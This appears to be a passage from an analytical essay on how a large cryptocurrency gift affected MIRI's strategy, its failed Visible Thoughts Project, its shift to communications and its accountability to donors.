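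MIRI therefore expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The change coincided with Malo Bourgon becoming chief executive, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

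### The Visible Thoughts Project

If the gift paid for any particular new project, it was most likely the Visible Thoughts Project, for which MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million in prizes in November 2021. MIRI wanted writers to produce long text-adventure stories in which the narrator wrote down the thinking behind each step. It planned to train a language model on these stories to produce readable thoughts before each new passage. Researchers could then edit the thoughts and check whether the story changed sensibly.

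MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 stories and a total of $1 million for the next 100. Each story was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words. MIRI guessed that 100 of them would take about 20 years of authors' time.

The project's timing fits the gift well. MIRI first tried the project privately in mid-2021, then went public because the work was moving too slowly. But neither announcement linked the prizes to the gift, and MIRI could have afforded the $1.2 million without it, since that was only an eighth of its net assets at the end of 2020. Another $20 million from the two cryptocurrency donors may have made the decision easier.

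Soares wrote that MIRI's bottleneck was its capacity to carry out projects like this one. The prizes were partly meant to find managers who could run a project with little supervision from MIRI's leaders. He also wrote that he knew of no plan with much hope of bringing about a very good future.

The project failed on both counts. MIRI received a successful partial story in January 2022, but in March 2023 it cut the rate for new work to $10 a step, half the rate implied by the original prizes. It stopped recruiting writers that October. MIRI announced in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was closing the project. It had found nobody to build an organization around the dataset, and machine learning had changed in the meantime.

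### Three readings of the record

The three readings below are interpretations of this record. MIRI has not endorsed any of them.

One reading is that the gift gave MIRI time to change its strategy. After December 2020, MIRI took about three years to settle on a new one. Without the gift, if nothing else had changed, it would have had only about 14 months of spending left at the end of 2022. That would have been a bad time to raise money, because cryptocurrency prices had collapsed, MIRI had largely given up its old program, and it had not yet seen the public reaction that persuaded it to start a new one. To raise money that winter, it might have had to promise more of the alignment research that donors had supported before. Instead, it could change its mind, hire new teams and publish a book before it held another fundraiser. MIRI said in December 2025 that producing and promoting the book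 had cost far more than the book had earned.

A second reading is that the gift changed little. MIRI gave up on its main research five months before the gift was announced, and it blamed a lack of progress, not a lack of money. That same month, it forecast spending $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021. It spent $6.8 million, despite receiving $20 million after making the forecast, and then cut spending further. MIRI attributed its turn to communication mostly to outside events, such as the release of ChatGPT, that would have happened without the gift.

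The least favorable reading is that the gift weakened outside scrutiny, because MIRI no longer had to ask for donations every year and tell donors what it had done with the last ones. Its reporting became thinner. It published no general strategy update between December 2020 and early 2024, and it sent no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. Donors could still see how much it spent from audited accounts such as MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025), but not whether the spending achieved anything. Late in 2024 a forum user, Roko, publicly asked what MIRI was doing. A member of its communications team replied that the year had looked quiet in large part because of the work of changing direction.

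The closest public criticism came from the reader who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post to ask for its past outputs and budgets. The reader suggested that even for secret projects, MIRI could give the general type of work, the hours spent and whether the project was still running. The reader argued that withholding most of its work seemed a poor way to raise substantial money from the public.

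The employee who replied defended MIRI's need for flexibility, and also said that people overestimate how much MIRI keeps secret for safety reasons and that it publishes some outputs and budget figures. The reader answered that other charities with equally varied projects still have to explain their results to donors who care about effectiveness.

When pressed for examples, the employee cited the book and MIRI's earlier mathematical research on agency as clear successes. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right decision but had produced essentially nothing.

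This critic does not mention the MKR gift, or argue that large reserves made MIRI less accountable.

### Money or ideas

These readings depend partly on what MIRI lacked in 2021. Most of the evidence suggests it was short of ideas and managers rather than money. In December 2020, before either cryptocurrency gift, MIRI described its funding situation as "good." Soares's comments on the Visible Thoughts Project also support this view. In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that more money would not obviously help the alignment field as a whole, because it would just produce more low-quality work.

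Soares and Yudkowsky made these comments after the gift, when they had little reason to complain about money. The 2020 statement is better evidence because it predates the gift. Together, the comments and the statement make it unlikely that MIRI had a promising plan in 2021 that it could not afford.

An organization without a plan still has to pay salaries while it looks for one, so the gift may have given MIRI more time even if MIRI lacked ideas. That lack of ideas could also mean that the gift prolonged work a poorer organization would have dropped, possibly including the failed research push of 2020 and 2021. That push may have been the last stage of the program begun in 2017 or a separate attempt, and the employee did not say how much of it came after May 2021.

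### Whether past donors would have paid sooner

The extra time the gift gave MIRI mattered less if MIRI could easily have raised money for its new strategy in 2022 or 2023. MIRI had no new strategy to fund in 2022, and Yudkowsky had even argued in September 2021 that trying to stir up public fear of AI research would probably backfire. The value of the extra time therefore depends on how easily MIRI could have raised money for the new strategy in 2023.

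At the end of 2024, MIRI was still unsure whether its earlier funders would support its new work. MIRI wrote in its update that year that it would have to "drastically change our plans and scale back our ambitions" if the work proved harder to fund. It was presumably at least as unsure a year earlier, when it had just chosen the strategy.

In the same post, however, MIRI thought that the new work might be easier to fund than the old, because the argument for it was simpler and less technical and many more people had heard of the risk. Several readers of the 2024 strategy update on the EA Forum welcomed the change, and one had hoped for it for some time. Another reader asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research group could make a difference in policy.

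In December 2025, donors finally had a chance to respond to the change of direction, and returning donors gave 62 percent of the money from individuals, according to MIRI. Moskovitz, whose money had supported the old research through Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million in early 2026. Many old supporters evidently accepted the change, but their gifts are weaker evidence that they would have accepted it in 2023. By 2025 MIRI had a bestseller and had spent two years hiring, and it had paid for those years mostly from reserves.

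Without the gift, MIRI could probably have raised some money in 2023, when public interest in AI risk was rising fast. But it spent $7.1 million that year, and none of its year-end campaigns from 2017 to 2019 had raised more than $2.5 million. It would have had to find a large donor willing to back a strategy with almost no track record, or build its new teams more slowly.

### Whether fundraising improves decisions

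MIRI's earlier history gives little reason to think donors would have pushed it toward better choices, so the worry about scrutiny matters less. MIRI ran fundraising campaigns every year from 2017 to 2019, while it was pursuing the research it later judged a failure. Several donors objected to its secrecy during those years, but MIRI kept the policy.

Open Philanthropy, a professional grantmaker, also found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to evaluate in 2016, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. It still recommended a larger grant the next year. MIRI's own leaders eventually lost faith in the research, in a year when funding was plentiful.

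There is a better case that fundraising makes MIRI disclose more. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI broke down its planned 2026 budget into about $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work. The employee who gave frank verdicts on past projects was also answering a potential donor's question. Both disclosures were useful, but neither provided the several years of outputs and costs that the reader had asked for.

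The same employee said that MIRI mostly asks whether a project is worth doing and then looks for the resources, often in an existing pool that it can allocate more or less freely. Large reserves make this possible. Donors might worry that this process lets weak projects through, though under stricter rules MIRI might never have attempted the book.

MIRI also gets criticism when it isn't asking for money. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence and planned to show a video in cinemas. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the ad did not define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten everyone. Such criticism may well be as good as a donor's, but MIRI can ignore it at no financial cost, and since the two large gifts of early 2026 it can afford to ignore most small donors too.
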